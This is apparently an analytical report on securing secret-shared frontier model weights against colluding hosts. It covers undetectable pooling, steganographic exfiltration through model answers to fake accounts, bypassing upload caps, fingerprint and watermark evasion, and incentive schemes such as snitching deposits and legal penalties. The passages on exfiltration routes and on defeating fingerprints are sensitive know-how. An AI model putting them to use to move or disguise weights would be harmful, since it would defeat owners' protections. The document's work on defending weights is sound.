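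The hosts could show the buyer that they hold real shares by jointly running the model on questions the buyer chooses, but this wouldn't show that they will deliver those same shares. Juels and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a market for leaked documents, where the seller encrypts a file in, for example, 100 pieces and decrypts a random 20 as a sample. If one piece is worthless, the sample misses it 80% of the time. If five are worthless, it misses all of them about a third of the time. One bad piece in a hundred matters more for a model than for a film, which would still be watchable, because a single scrambled layer may make the model useless.

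The size of the shares is a manageable problem. If a model has a trillion weights and each share of a weight takes 8 bytes, as it does when hosts work modulo 2^64, every host holds 8 terabytes. No blockchain contract could hold that much, but in the design by Juels and colleagues, the encrypted file can be stored elsewhere while the contract holds short fingerprints of it and handles only the key. Sending 8 terabytes takes under two hours at 10 gigabits per second. The hard part is proving, before the buyer pays, that the encrypted file really contains the model. Paying in instalments doesn't solve this, because a model can't produce answers without its last few layers, so most of the value arrives with the final piece.

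### Hiding the money

Payments on Ethereum are public, and Soóki-Tóth and colleagues concede that this may put validators off. They suggest hiding the details with cryptographic proofs, but leave this to future work. Large payments pose another problem, because they may be easier to hide than to spend. Juels and colleagues cite research finding that criminals struggle to cash out large amounts of bitcoin anonymously. They also cite evidence that the FBI failed to locate most of the bitcoin belonging to the operator of Silk Road, an illegal online market, even after seizing his laptop.

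Companies have simpler methods. Two cloud firms that already trade with each other could hide a $100 million payment in an overpriced computing contract, though their auditors might ask about it. If both hosts want the model for their own use, neither has to pay the other.

### Whether companies need a blockchain

Two or three colluding hosts of a frontier model would gain little from a smart contract, and the blockchain would keep a permanent record of their crime. Smart contracts are most useful to people who don't know each other and may never deal again. These hosts would know who their partners are and would expect to receive shares of the owner's next model as well, so the prospect of later deals can replace enforcement. With the payoffs in the table, a host that cheats its partner gains an extra $190 million once and gives up $100 million on every later model. Two later models are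 enough to make cheating unprofitable, as long as neither host knows which model will be the last. Each company could also ruin the other by revealing what they had done.

An administrator at one host probably doesn't know which employees at another would take a bribe, and asking around is dangerous. A buyer who approaches employees one by one risks being reported, which is how the Tesla plot ended. A standing offer on a blockchain would let corrupt employees come forward under pseudonyms, and a Dark DAO could hold their pledges until people at enough hosts had joined. They wouldn't have to act together, either. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reconstruction box" that holders can make from their shares even if there are too few of them to reach the threshold. The box outputs the secret once somebody adds the missing shares. But the owner would also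 see an offer that is open to every employee, and could replace the shares before enough of them had been sold.

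## Why pooled shares leave no trace, and what evidence might surface

An offer posted on a blockchain at least warns the owner, but hosts can pool their shares in private without the owner noticing, because making a copy changes nothing that the owner can see.

A host computes each protocol message from its share, the messages it has received and fresh random numbers. Copying the share to another disk changes none of these, so a host that has passed its share on sends exactly what an honest host would send. Any test the owner runs on the messages therefore flags colluding hosts exactly as often as honest ones. Dziembowski and colleagues reach the same conclusion for secret sharing in general. The owner can't tell that the hosts have colluded, let alone prove it to anyone else, unless she can listen to the channel between them.

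*P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, assumes that its two servers follow the protocol and share nothing beyond what it requires. An owner relying on such an assumption can check whether the servers follow the protocol, but not whether they share anything more.

Active cheating is easier to catch because it changes a message. In one common defence, the hosts also hold shares of a second number, which is the weight multiplied by a key that no host knows. Suppose the weight is 7, the key is 20 and the arithmetic is modulo 101, so the second number is 39 (140 − 101). If a host adds 1 to its share of the weight, the weight becomes 8 and the second number should be 59. To pass the check, the host must add exactly 20 to its share of the second number, but it doesn't know the key. It has one chance in 101 of guessing right, and practically no chance with a modulus of realistic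 size.

Stronger checks can detect an altered result even if all the servers collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on running decision trees on two servers, describes systems in which all the servers jointly prove that they computed the result correctly. Two colluding servers can still combine their shares and read the secret.

Colluding hosts can run private prompts through the shared computation without adding to the owner's count of Beaver triples. Each multiplication uses up a triple, and an owner who supplies the triples can count them, but the hosts can make their own or reuse old ones. Reuse is dangerous only for hosts that want to keep secrets from each other.

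Some physical secrets are harder to copy. Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, proposes storing secrets for heirs as a microscopic relief on glass discs. Prost estimates that digitising one side would take about 110 hours with laboratory equipment and leave physical evidence, whereas pooling digital shares "leaves no trace". Discs wouldn't work for model weights, because one side would yield about 74 megabytes by Prost's estimates, and the hosts would still need a digital copy to compute with.

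### How much data has to move

The 8-terabyte share of a trillion-weight model fits on one hard drive. The hosts could also transfer it over a network in a month at about 25 megabits per second, or 0.25% of the capacity of a 10-gigabit link.

The hosts could also hide a transferred share in their lawful traffic. In the Beaver procedure, each host sends two 8-byte numbers per multiplication. If a trillion-weight model used every weight once for each token (a word or part of a word), each host would send 16 terabytes per token, twice the size of its share. Practical protocols mask whole matrices at once and send far less, but hosts serving a large model to many customers would still exchange a lot of random-looking data every day. *Silent Guardians* describes a protocol in which the servers don't need to communicate with each other, and argues that this makes non-collusion a less demanding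 assumption in practice. Any connection between such servers would look suspicious. Current protocols for transformers require constant interaction, so a connection between their hosts isn't evidence of collusion.

Thieves can usually compress the data they take. Brown and colleagues tested how far an intruder could compress ordinary, unsplit weights. They sorted small groups of neighbouring weights into clusters, stored only the cluster number for each group, and then did the same with the remaining errors. This compression damages the model, but the thief can repair it with further training after the theft.

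They shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about 14-fold, although they call it 16-fold. After repair training on a billion tokens, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% originally. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give. They claim a range of 16- to 100-fold, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker. At 28-fold compression, the small model's score fell to 48.4%. They also report 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, but measured only the error in the weights, not how well the model worked afterwards.

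Compression matters so much to Brown and colleagues because their intruder has to smuggle the weights out of the data centre, hidden in the model's answers to fake accounts. The number of days this takes is

T = M·c/(E·N·s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts and s the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the chance of discovery is r per day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − r)^T.

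One estimate for a model of 1.8 trillion weights assumes up to 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the text carrying hidden data. It also assumes a 0.1% chance each day that the theft is discovered. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days and succeeds about 0.25% of the time. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

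Their method wouldn't work on a share, because it relies on patterns in the weights and a share consists of uniformly random numbers, which no program can shrink without losing information. But the other host doesn't need all of it. In the earlier example, the owner split the weight 7 into 62 and 45. If the hosts know that every weight is between 0 and 9, they need only the last digits, because 2 + 5 = 7. The same works for additive shares modulo 2^64. A weight between −8 and 8, stored with 16 binary places, needs only 20 of the 64 bits, so a host can leave out the top 44. This reduces the 8 terabytes to 2.5, and the host can also leave out some of the lowest bits if a little imprecision doesn't matter.

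In some systems, the hosts need to exchange very little data to pool their shares. When an owner splits the weights into two additive shares, the first is a long list of random numbers. A common shortcut is to send the first host a 16-byte seed instead of the whole list. The host expands the seed with a pseudorandom generator, a program that always turns the same seed into the same list. The first host could read the seed to the second over the telephone as 32 hexadecimal characters. The second could then regenerate the list, add its own share and read every weight.

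Shamir's scheme allows the same shortcut for up to t − 1 shares. In a three-of-five scheme, two hosts could hold seeds, and a third host with a full share would need only 32 bytes from them to rebuild the model. The owner can prevent this by expanding the seeds itself and sending each host the full list, but this makes the upload much larger.

### What limits on outgoing traffic can do

Brown and colleagues call strict limits on uploads one of the simplest and most effective defences against weight theft. A server that answers customers in text needs to send very little data, so a cap near that amount leaves little spare capacity for sending out stolen weights. This defence suits split weights when the thief is an intruder or a dishonest employee, because he must get a large file past the cap at each of t hosts.

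The cap is much weaker against the host itself, which controls its own network equipment and can raise the cap or bypass it. An owner could insist that another company run the equipment, but the cap would still have to leave room for the traffic between hosts. If 1% of a 10-gigabit link were spare, 8 terabytes would get through in about a week. A cap on volume can't stop a 16-byte seed, and it doesn't apply to data carried out on a hard drive.

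### What a small chance of detection can protect

If the owner can't see pooling happen, deterrence depends on the chance that evidence appears later. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, calculated how valuable a secret can be before k hosts profit from stealing it. Each host keeps its share in a TEE, and each break-in has a chance p of exposure. If these chances are independent, the whole plot stays hidden with probability (1 − p)^k, and each host gets 1/k of the secret's value, ω. Otherwise each host pays a penalty C. Pooling doesn't pay as long as

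(1 − p)^k · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) · C,

or, solving for the value of the secret,

ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C/(1 − p)^k.

The first line of the paper's derivation gives the chance of exposure as p^k, the chance that all k break-ins come to light. The paper's result and appendix, and the figures below, instead use 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one does. For two hosts and p = 1%, the limit is about 0.04C, so protecting a $10 billion model requires a penalty of nearly $250 billion for each host. With p^k, that penalty would be $50 trillion.

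Stephenson and colleagues assume that hosts get nothing from the secret if they are caught. But a court can't be sure of finding every copy of the weights, so hosts who are caught might keep the benefit. Lin and colleagues allow for this by comparing the full value of the leak with the coalition's expected fine. The table gives the penalty per host that would protect a $10 billion model under each assumption.

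| Colluding hosts | Chance of exposure per host | Penalty per host if exposed hosts lose the model | Penalty per host if they keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | $246 billion | $251 billion |
| 2 | 10% | $21 billion | $26 billion |
| 2 | 50% | $1.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | 1% | $109 billion | $112 billion |
| 3 | 10% | $9.0 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 | 50% | $0.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
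| 5 | 1% | $39 billion | $41 billion |
| 5 | 10% | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 5 | 50% | $0.06 billion | $2.1 billion |

Requiring more hosts helps because each gets a smaller part of the prize and there are more chances for one of them to be exposed. When p is small, the value a given penalty can protect therefore grows roughly with the square of k.

Stephenson and colleagues give an example with five cloud companies, three of which would have to collude. They set C at $7.5 billion, a fifth of the estimated present value of all TEE cloud business, and p at 0.5%. They find that this protects a secret worth about $1 billion. This result depends on their assumption that large plots are much easier to spot than independent break-ins would be. If the break-ins are independent, the same penalty protects a secret worth only about $340 million.

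Even p = 0.5% may be too optimistic for split weights. Stephenson and colleagues expect some exposure because breaking into a TEE can leave marks in its firmware or logs. A host with a share on an ordinary disk can copy it without breaking into anything, so its risk of exposure comes almost entirely from what happens after the copy leaves. Some past compromises stayed hidden for years.

### Recognising a stolen copy

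The model itself may appear in public. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The French developer Mistral confirmed that the model was one of its own, which it had given to early-access customers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as a reason to develop fingerprints, tests that show whether one model derives from another.

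A thief can disguise a stolen model by fine-tuning it (training it further). In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a fingerprint meant to survive this. They run 200 prompts through the original and suspect models and record how strongly each layer changes the internal state, how that change compares with the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. They treat a similarity score of 0.5 or more between the two records as a match.

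The table compares their fingerprint with four older ones. The middle columns give the similarity between Llama-2-7B and three models that other developers made by training it further. The last column comes from a separate test on 56 models from seven families.

| What the fingerprint compares | After 5 million tokens | After 13 billion tokens | After 700 billion tokens | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
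| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, directly | 0.998 | 0.928 | 0.508 | 100% |
| Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 0.994 | 0.463 | 0.016 | 100% |
| Internal states | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0% |
| Shifts in attention | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 28.6% |
| Changes from layer to layer (Tang and colleagues) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

After the heaviest fine-tuning, comparing the weights directly still gives a match, but only just, and the other weight-based fingerprint fails completely. The fingerprint based on internal states wrongly matches every unrelated pair, and the one based on shifts in attention wrongly matches about 71% of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the attention fingerprint in *AttnDiff* and reported scores below 0.22 for unrelated families, but Tang and colleagues got an average of 0.75 for unrelated pairs with the same method.

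Similarity scores between independently trained models can run high for two reasons. The usual measure is biased when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 before a correction for this bias and 0.001 after it. Models trained on similar text also develop similar internal states, and the correction doesn't remove that similarity. An owner who relied on these scores could easily accuse an innocent competitor.

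Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own fingerprint. They trained two models to score low on it, using their own prompts because a thief wouldn't know the owner's. The scores fell towards −1 on those prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts. This is encouraging, but the attack lasted only 1,000 training steps, and the largest model in their main accuracy test had 14 billion weights, a small fraction of a frontier model's.

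Their method requires access to the suspect model's internal states. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't run the model but requires its weight file. A court could order a suspect to hand over the file if the owner already had enough evidence to persuade it.

An owner who can only send questions to a suspect chatbot is in a worse position. Owners usually find or plant questions that only their model answers in a particular way. Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes of this type against a dishonest company running the model. They defeated eight completely, one on 94% of its test questions and one on 65%, while the models stayed useful to ordinary customers. One of their simplest attacks stops the model from beginning its answer with its most likely words, because a planted answer is usually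 the most likely one. A company accused because its chatbot sounds like the owner's can also reply that it distilled the model from public answers.

All of these methods depend on the thief letting someone else use the model. An intelligence service that runs it only on its own computers may never give the owner anything to test.

### Finding out who leaked it

Even a perfect match shows only that a model came from the owner's weights. Other traces in the weights also don't identify who copied them. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that researchers used a new technique to infer which chips had trained several open models, which is evidence only about how developers made those models.

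A watermark can carry more information because the owner chooses what to put in it. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message, long enough to record the time and the data centre, in one layer of a model. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they recovered it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less than the 700 billion tokens in the fingerprint tests, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermark also can't help with a copy stolen before the owner added it.

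When each site hosts a whole copy of a model, the owner can watermark each copy differently, so that a leaked copy points to one site. Hosts of split weights hold shares of a single model, which has one watermark. A three-of-five scheme has ten possible groups of three hosts, and all ten would rebuild the same weights with the same watermark, so the watermark can't show which group's shares were used. If the scheme needs every host's share, either every share leaked or the leak came from the owner, which had the whole model before splitting it. In both schemes, the watermark can't rule out the owner's staff or show whether hosts sold their shares or lost them to an intruder.

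Dziembowski and colleagues explain why an owner cannot rely on finding a signed share at the wrong host as evidence of collusion. A host can remove the signature before passing its share on, or the hosts can use the shares in a joint computation without exchanging them. An owner working with one host could also frame another, because the owner knows every share. For the same reason, a defector who produces another host's share may convince the owner but not a court. Messages and payment records would be better evidence, and some cryptographic schemes are designed to make collusion itself produce a proof.

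Intelligence agencies might learn of a deal from an informant or an intercepted message. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. This shows governments are willing to name companies, but distillation is easier to detect than pooling because distillers must send their questions to the owner's servers. Agencies may also refuse to explain how they know something, which makes the information hard to use in court.

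Network operators and data centres also keep records, which could show that two hosts exchanged 8 terabytes on a certain night but not what the encrypted data contained. The hosts' own records help only if someone examines them honestly, and even then the facts can take weeks to emerge. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, discovered misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. It first said that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models. After a further break-in on 24 October, it disclosed on 10 November that the attackers had reached incomplete model weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Fireworks had hired outside investigators and was trying to find out what had happened, whereas colluding hosts would try to conceal it.

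The chance of a penalty is therefore the product of several chances. Suppose a stolen copy has a 30% chance of surfacing, the owner has a 90% chance of recognising it, and investigators then have a 10% chance of proving which hosts were responsible, for an overall chance of 2.7%. If two hosts would keep the benefit of a $10 billion model even after exposure, deterring them would take a penalty of about $185 billion each. Raising the investigators' chance from 10% to 50% would cut that to $37 billion, while perfect recognition through fingerprinting would cut it only to about $167 billion.

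## Deposits, rewards for informers and legal liability

Hosts that pool their shares are best placed to prove that they did so. An owner could take a deposit from every host and promise the money to whichever one informs on the others. But a host might then invent a plot to collect the deposits, so the owner needs proof that only real colluders can produce.

### Pooling that produces its own proof

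Dziembowski and colleagues designed secret sharing with snitching for this purpose. It depends on a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can practically trace back to the input. One graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, but hosts computing them through MPC are far slower because common hash functions have no algebraic structure that offers a shortcut.

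Suppose there are two hosts. Each picks a long random number and keeps it to itself, and the owner picks a much shorter number, y. All three use MPC to compute a hash, z, of the hosts' combined numbers followed by y. They give z to a judge, which can be a smart contract. The owner then encrypts the secret with a key derived from y and sends the result to the hosts.

To decrypt it, the hosts have to try values of y until the hash equals z. This is too slow in MPC, so one host has to learn the other's number and do the search on its own computer. That host then has an input that hashes to z, which it could not have found if the other host had kept its number secret. It can send this input to the judge as proof.

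The hosts might still find y inside MPC by luck, and then neither would have the proof. The full scheme therefore uses many such puzzles, and the key depends on all of them. Suppose there are 128 puzzles and the owner expects colluders to compute at most 10 trillion hashes in MPC while the deposits are in place. Under the scheme's formula, the search would then take about 140 trillion hashes. A graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second would finish in just under four hours.

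Dziembowski and colleagues prove two properties. "Punishability" means that if colluders learn anything about the secret, one of them almost certainly ends up with proof against another. They can't avoid this by rebuilding the secret only occasionally, because a 10% chance of rebuilding it carries about a 10% chance of producing the proof. "Unframability" means that the owner and all the other hosts can't produce a proof against a host that kept its number to itself, even if they work together.

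Punishability explicitly assumes that no single adversary controls t or more hosts. An intruder who has broken into three hosts of a three-of-five scheme can do the search alone and has no accomplice who could inform on him. Dziembowski and colleagues regard security as impossible in this case.

The colluders can also choose who does the search. If they always send their numbers to the same leader, only the leader can inform. That leader could be an outside buyer, such as an intelligence service that pays each host for its number. The service would then hold the only proof, and a reward is unlikely to make it come forward.

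The colluders could also have a trusted machine do the search and return only the secret, so that none of them sees the proof. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) present a stronger version of the scheme that remains secure even when colluders can rely on a trusted third party. In this version, honest hosts also don't have to compute hashes in MPC. The original scheme requires 3,200 such hashes for five hosts with a threshold below five, if it uses 128 puzzles for each pair.

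*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) covers hosts that sell their shares inside a reconstruction box. Tracing the sellers doesn't depend on hashing being slow in MPC. However, someone has to obtain the box and test it, and hosts that collude only with each other never need to build one.

### What an informer has to be paid

Someone with proof also needs a reason to submit it. Kelkar and colleagues calculate how large the reward has to be when pooling is worth V to each colluder. Each host deposits slightly more than V + γ, where γ is a safety margin that the owner chooses. If exactly one report arrives, the sender receives the colluders' deposits. If two or more arrive, the contract destroys the deposits and pays nobody, because reports are anonymous and one informer could have sent them all.

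If two hosts of a $10 billion model need each other's shares, each would gain $5 billion by pooling them. With a margin of $1 billion, each deposits just over $6 billion. The table shows each host's result after pooling, in billions of dollars, with the first host's listed first.

| | Second host keeps quiet | Second host reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First host keeps quiet | 5, 5 | −1, 11 |
| First host reports | 11, −1 | −1, −1 |

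If only one host informs, it receives $12 billion, half of which is its own deposit, and still has the model, so neither host can count on the other to stay silent. Unless both stay silent, at least one ends up worse off than if it had stayed honest, so a host that thinks ahead won't pool in the first place.

The deposits work only if the owner has estimated V correctly. If it had valued the $5 billion model at $1 billion, each host would have deposited about $0.5 billion plus the margin, and could have accepted losing that deposit to get the weights. The estimate must also cover all later use of the weights, because leaked weights continue to earn money, as Lin and colleagues stress. Kelkar and colleagues suspect that no good scheme exists for secrets whose value changes suddenly. The value of frontier weights could easily jump, for example when someone discovers that the model can find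 flaws in widely used software.

### The colluders' own contract

The hosts can respond with their own contract, into which each pays a second deposit. The contract destroys all of these counter-deposits if anyone reports. It doesn't have to identify the informer, so reporting anonymously doesn't save the informer's counter-deposit. In the example, a host gains $6 billion by reporting on a partner who stays silent, so a counter-deposit of $6 billion removes the incentive to report.

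Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough counter-deposit defeats every scheme of this type, even one that identifies all the colluders. If all n hosts are needed, a counter-deposit of n − 1 times the owner's deposit is always enough, because an informer can't win more than the other hosts have deposited.

The colluders can often manage with a smaller counter-deposit by agreeing that one of them will report. Suppose the first host reports, collects the $12 billion and passes slightly more than $1 billion to the second. This payment covers the second host's loss and leaves the first almost $10 billion ahead. The counter-deposit only has to ensure that the first host pays, so slightly more than $1 billion is enough.

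The scheme withstands counter-deposits of up to (t − 1)γ from each colluder, where t is the threshold and γ is each host's deposit. Kelkar and colleagues show that no scheme with the same deposit can do better when only one colluder has the proof. Each extra dollar that a host deposits raises this limit by $1 if the threshold is two, and by $999 if it is 1,000.

The next table shows the deposits that would protect a $10 billion model against counter-deposits of $10 billion per host, if the threshold equals the number of hosts.

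| Hosts | Each host's part of the prize | Deposit per host | All deposits together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $5 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | $3.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 10 | $1 billion | $2.1 billion | $21.1 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 billion |

Adding hosts makes each deposit smaller, but the total always exceeds the model's value because each host must deposit more than its share of that value.

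Dong and colleagues had earlier found a way around a secret contract that holds two cheating clouds to the same wrong answer. The client offers a "Traitor's contract", which forgives one cloud if it gives the agreed wrong answer and then reports the plot. The informer keeps its counter-deposit because it gave the answer that the secret contract required. Running each of the contracts on Ethereum cost less than $1.

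This escape does not work if the counter-contract penalises reporting itself, as in Kelkar and colleagues' model, where everyone can see that a report has arrived. The Traitor's contract also relies on a wrong answer that a third party can check, but hosts that pool their shares still give correct answers.

An informer could instead wait until the counter-deposits have been returned. Kelkar and colleagues use this against one-off customers, who won't leave money locked up forever just to buy a service secretly. Two hosts that expect to work together for years might well leave theirs locked up.

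### Races that catch innocent hosts

Gong and colleagues, writing about private database lookups, illustrate their approach with a guessing game. A referee picks a random bit and splits it among k players, who can learn it only by combining all their shares. The first to announce it correctly wins $2, and each of the others loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4, so guessing at random loses $1 on average. If the players pool their shares and race to announce it, a player with no speed advantage loses $1 on average when there are two players and $2.80 when there are five.

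Their scheme for real lookups uses the same race. For a single lookup with two servers, the fee plus half the penalty has to exceed what the secret is worth to a server. If each of two hosts would gain $5 billion from the weights and the fee is negligible, the penalty has to be more than $10 billion. The scheme needs no reward in this case, because a colluder reports to avoid being the one who pays the penalty.

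If lookups continue indefinitely, the scheme also needs rewards and many more servers than any one lookup uses, so that no server receives valuable queries often. This design suits Ethereum, where thousands of computers hold the same public data, but not model weights, because every host would need a share several terabytes in size and every request involves the same secret.

A race to prove knowledge of the secret shows that hosts colluded, but not which ones. The simplest scheme in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) rewards the first host to prove that it knows the secret and penalises all the others. If any three of seven hosts can rebuild the secret and three collude to do so, the four innocent hosts lose money along with two of the colluders.

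To avoid this, the owner can restrict which groups are able to rebuild the secret. Seven hosts can form 35 groups of three, and the owner can choose seven of these groups so that every pair of hosts appears together in exactly one. If only those seven groups can rebuild the secret and two colluders report, the contract can identify the third.

This has two drawbacks. Three badly placed host failures can make the secret unrecoverable, whereas an ordinary three-of-seven scheme survives the loss of any four hosts. The deterrent is also guaranteed only if all seven hosts act in their own financial interest, while the simpler scheme still works if one of them doesn't.

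These schemes all rely on colluders being willing to betray each other. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) considers coalitions whose members trust each other completely. Payments can at most limit the size of such a coalition, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. That is little help to an owner with a threshold of two or three, since a coalition of that size is enough to recover the secret.

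### A secret that the owner already knows

Knowing the secret is poor evidence of collusion when the owner knows it too. Kelkar and colleagues discuss this problem for cryptocurrency wallets but leave it to future work. If a customer keeps a copy of her key and stores shares of it with several companies as a backup, she can falsely accuse them by submitting the key herself. Allowing only the companies to report doesn't help, because she could give the key to one of them and split the reward.

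An owner of model weights is in the same position as that customer. In the two-host example, the owner could secretly give the weights to one host, which would report, collect $12 billion and share the $6 billion profit with the owner, even though the other host had done nothing wrong. A thief who stole the weights from the owner's offices could do the same by passing the file to a host. No sensible company would post a deposit on these terms.

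For private wallets whose value only the customer knows, Kelkar and colleagues suggest treating the deposits as insurance. The customer states how much she could lose and receives that amount if someone proves collusion. The researchers argue that she and the hosts can't profit together from a false claim, because her payout comes from the hosts' deposits and anything the hosts take from her wallet is her loss.

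This argument fails for weights when the threshold is below n. Suppose two of five hosts can rebuild a $10 billion model and each of the five has deposited $6 billion. If the owner and two of the hosts stage a leak, the contract takes all $30 billion, pays $12 billion to the informer and $10 billion to the owner, and destroys the rest. The plotters put in $12 billion and get back $22 billion, while the three honest hosts lose $18 billion. The owner also still has its model, unlike a customer whose wallet has been emptied.

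Secret sharing with snitching stops an owner from framing a host, as Dziembowski and colleagues claim, because its proof contains random numbers that the hosts chose and the owner never saw. Kelkar and colleagues are also right that an owner can frame a host when the secret itself serves as proof.

### Telling lawful computation from pooling

However, hosts that used the snitching scheme could not run the model. Each would hold some random numbers and an encrypted file, which they could not decrypt without the search that reveals the secret to one of them. Kelkar and colleagues note that a committee using the scheme for a wallet can't even sign a payment without revealing the key to a member. The scheme prevents secret joint computation only by making all joint computation impractical, but hosts of split weights have to compute on their shares for every customer.

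The scheme could still protect a backup copy of the weights that nobody is meant to open before an agreed date. But Dziembowski and colleagues point out that the proofs become meaningless once the holders have lawfully rebuilt the secret.

In Gong and colleagues' lookup scheme, the evidence is the output of some non-trivial function of the secret. This works when nobody is supposed to compute on the secret. But every answer a language model gives is a function of its weights, so any customer with a chat transcript would have such evidence.

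Kelkar and colleagues come closest to a solution with what they call a transparent service. The servers jointly hold a key, and a public log records every lawful request. A customer who has received an answer to an unlogged request can use that answer to prove that the servers worked in secret. This suits digital signatures, because anyone can check that a signature is valid and that the log contains no request for it.

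A chatbot's answer doesn't carry that kind of proof. The hosts could attach a cryptographic certificate showing that they ran the owner's model, but they would leave it off the answers they sold in secret. Customers often want a log that reveals nothing about their requests, but Kelkar and colleagues prove that such a log makes informing impossible, because the judge can't tell whether the request behind an answer is in it. And if the hosts use the model only for themselves, there is no customer to inform on them.

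Therefore, none of these schemes can distinguish lawful from unlawful use of split weights while the model is in service. An owner would have to rely on evidence that a person can judge, such as messages, payments and testimony.

### What contracts and courts would add

Standard cloud contracts offer a model's owner little compensation. Amazon's standard agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, and excludes lost profits. Under those terms, an owner paying $1 billion a year could recover at most $1 billion after losing a $10 billion model. Google Cloud's standard terms have a similar cap but lift it for fraud and infringement of intellectual property, including trade secrets. Frontier developers can negotiate better terms, though they seldom publish them.

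Liability caps often don't cover deliberate wrongdoing. California law voids contract terms that excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court ruled that this also applies to terms that only limit damages. A host in California that sold its share would probably owe the full loss, while one that carelessly let an intruder copy it might owe only a year's fees. A guilty host would therefore have a strong reason to claim it was hacked, and the owner might not be able to prove otherwise.

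Trade-secret law allows much larger penalties. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can recover its losses and any further profit the thief made, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In a criminal case, a court can fine a company up to three times the secret's value to that company, including the research costs it avoided.

If the courts valued the model at $10 billion when setting both damages and the fine, a host could face $30 billion in damages and a $30 billion fine. With a 2.7% chance of having to pay, as in the earlier example, the expected penalty is $1.6 billion. Each of two hosts would gain $5 billion, so even the legal maximum wouldn't deter them unless the chance of paying rose above about 8%.

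No plaintiff has ever collected close to $60 billion for a stolen trade secret. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion against its rival Pegasystems, but an appeals court threw out the award two years later. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's source code. Hytera's US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy about three months later, and judges later reduced the award.

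### Informers who never signed anything

Competition authorities have rewarded informers for decades by granting immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN escaped a European fine of about €1.2 billion this way, while four other manufacturers were fined €2.9 billion between them in 2016. The cartel had run for 14 years. Such a reward would be much less useful for model weights if informers waited even one year to confess, because the weights might lose most of their value in that time.

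An owner could promise not to sue the first host that informs on the others, but that promise wouldn't bind prosecutors. Rewarding the hosts' employees for informing looks more promising. Pooling probably requires several engineers and managers at each company, and a counter-contract between the companies doesn't penalise an engineer who never signed it. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid one whistleblower $279 million. An owner could offer $50 million for evidence that stands up in court, which would change an employee's life even though it is a tiny part of the $12 billion that a host would receive in the scheme above.

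Such a reward might also tempt an employee to arrange a leak and then report it. Paying only for evidence of a decision by the company's managers would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude cases where the buyer had bribed a few administrators, who have more to fear from prison and less to gain from confessing.

### Who could afford the deposits

Insurance can't easily replace a deposit. California law, for example, doesn't let insurers cover losses that the insured caused wilfully. And if a host could insure itself against the penalty for its own theft, the penalty would no longer deter it. The owner could insure its model instead, but a single $10 billion claim would use up two-thirds of the roughly $15 billion that cyber insurers worldwide collected in premiums in 2024.

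The largest cloud companies could post deposits on the scale of the two-host example. At the end of September 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft each had between $94 billion and $102 billion in cash and short-term investments. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, had about $2 billion, less than every deposit in the table above except the last.

A deposit can earn interest while it is locked up. If a host's capital costs it 8% a year and the deposit earns 4%, locking up $6 billion costs the host $240 million a year. Two hosts would presumably pass on the combined $480 million to the owner. That would add a little over 1% to the computing bill of a developer that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, as Anthropic does.

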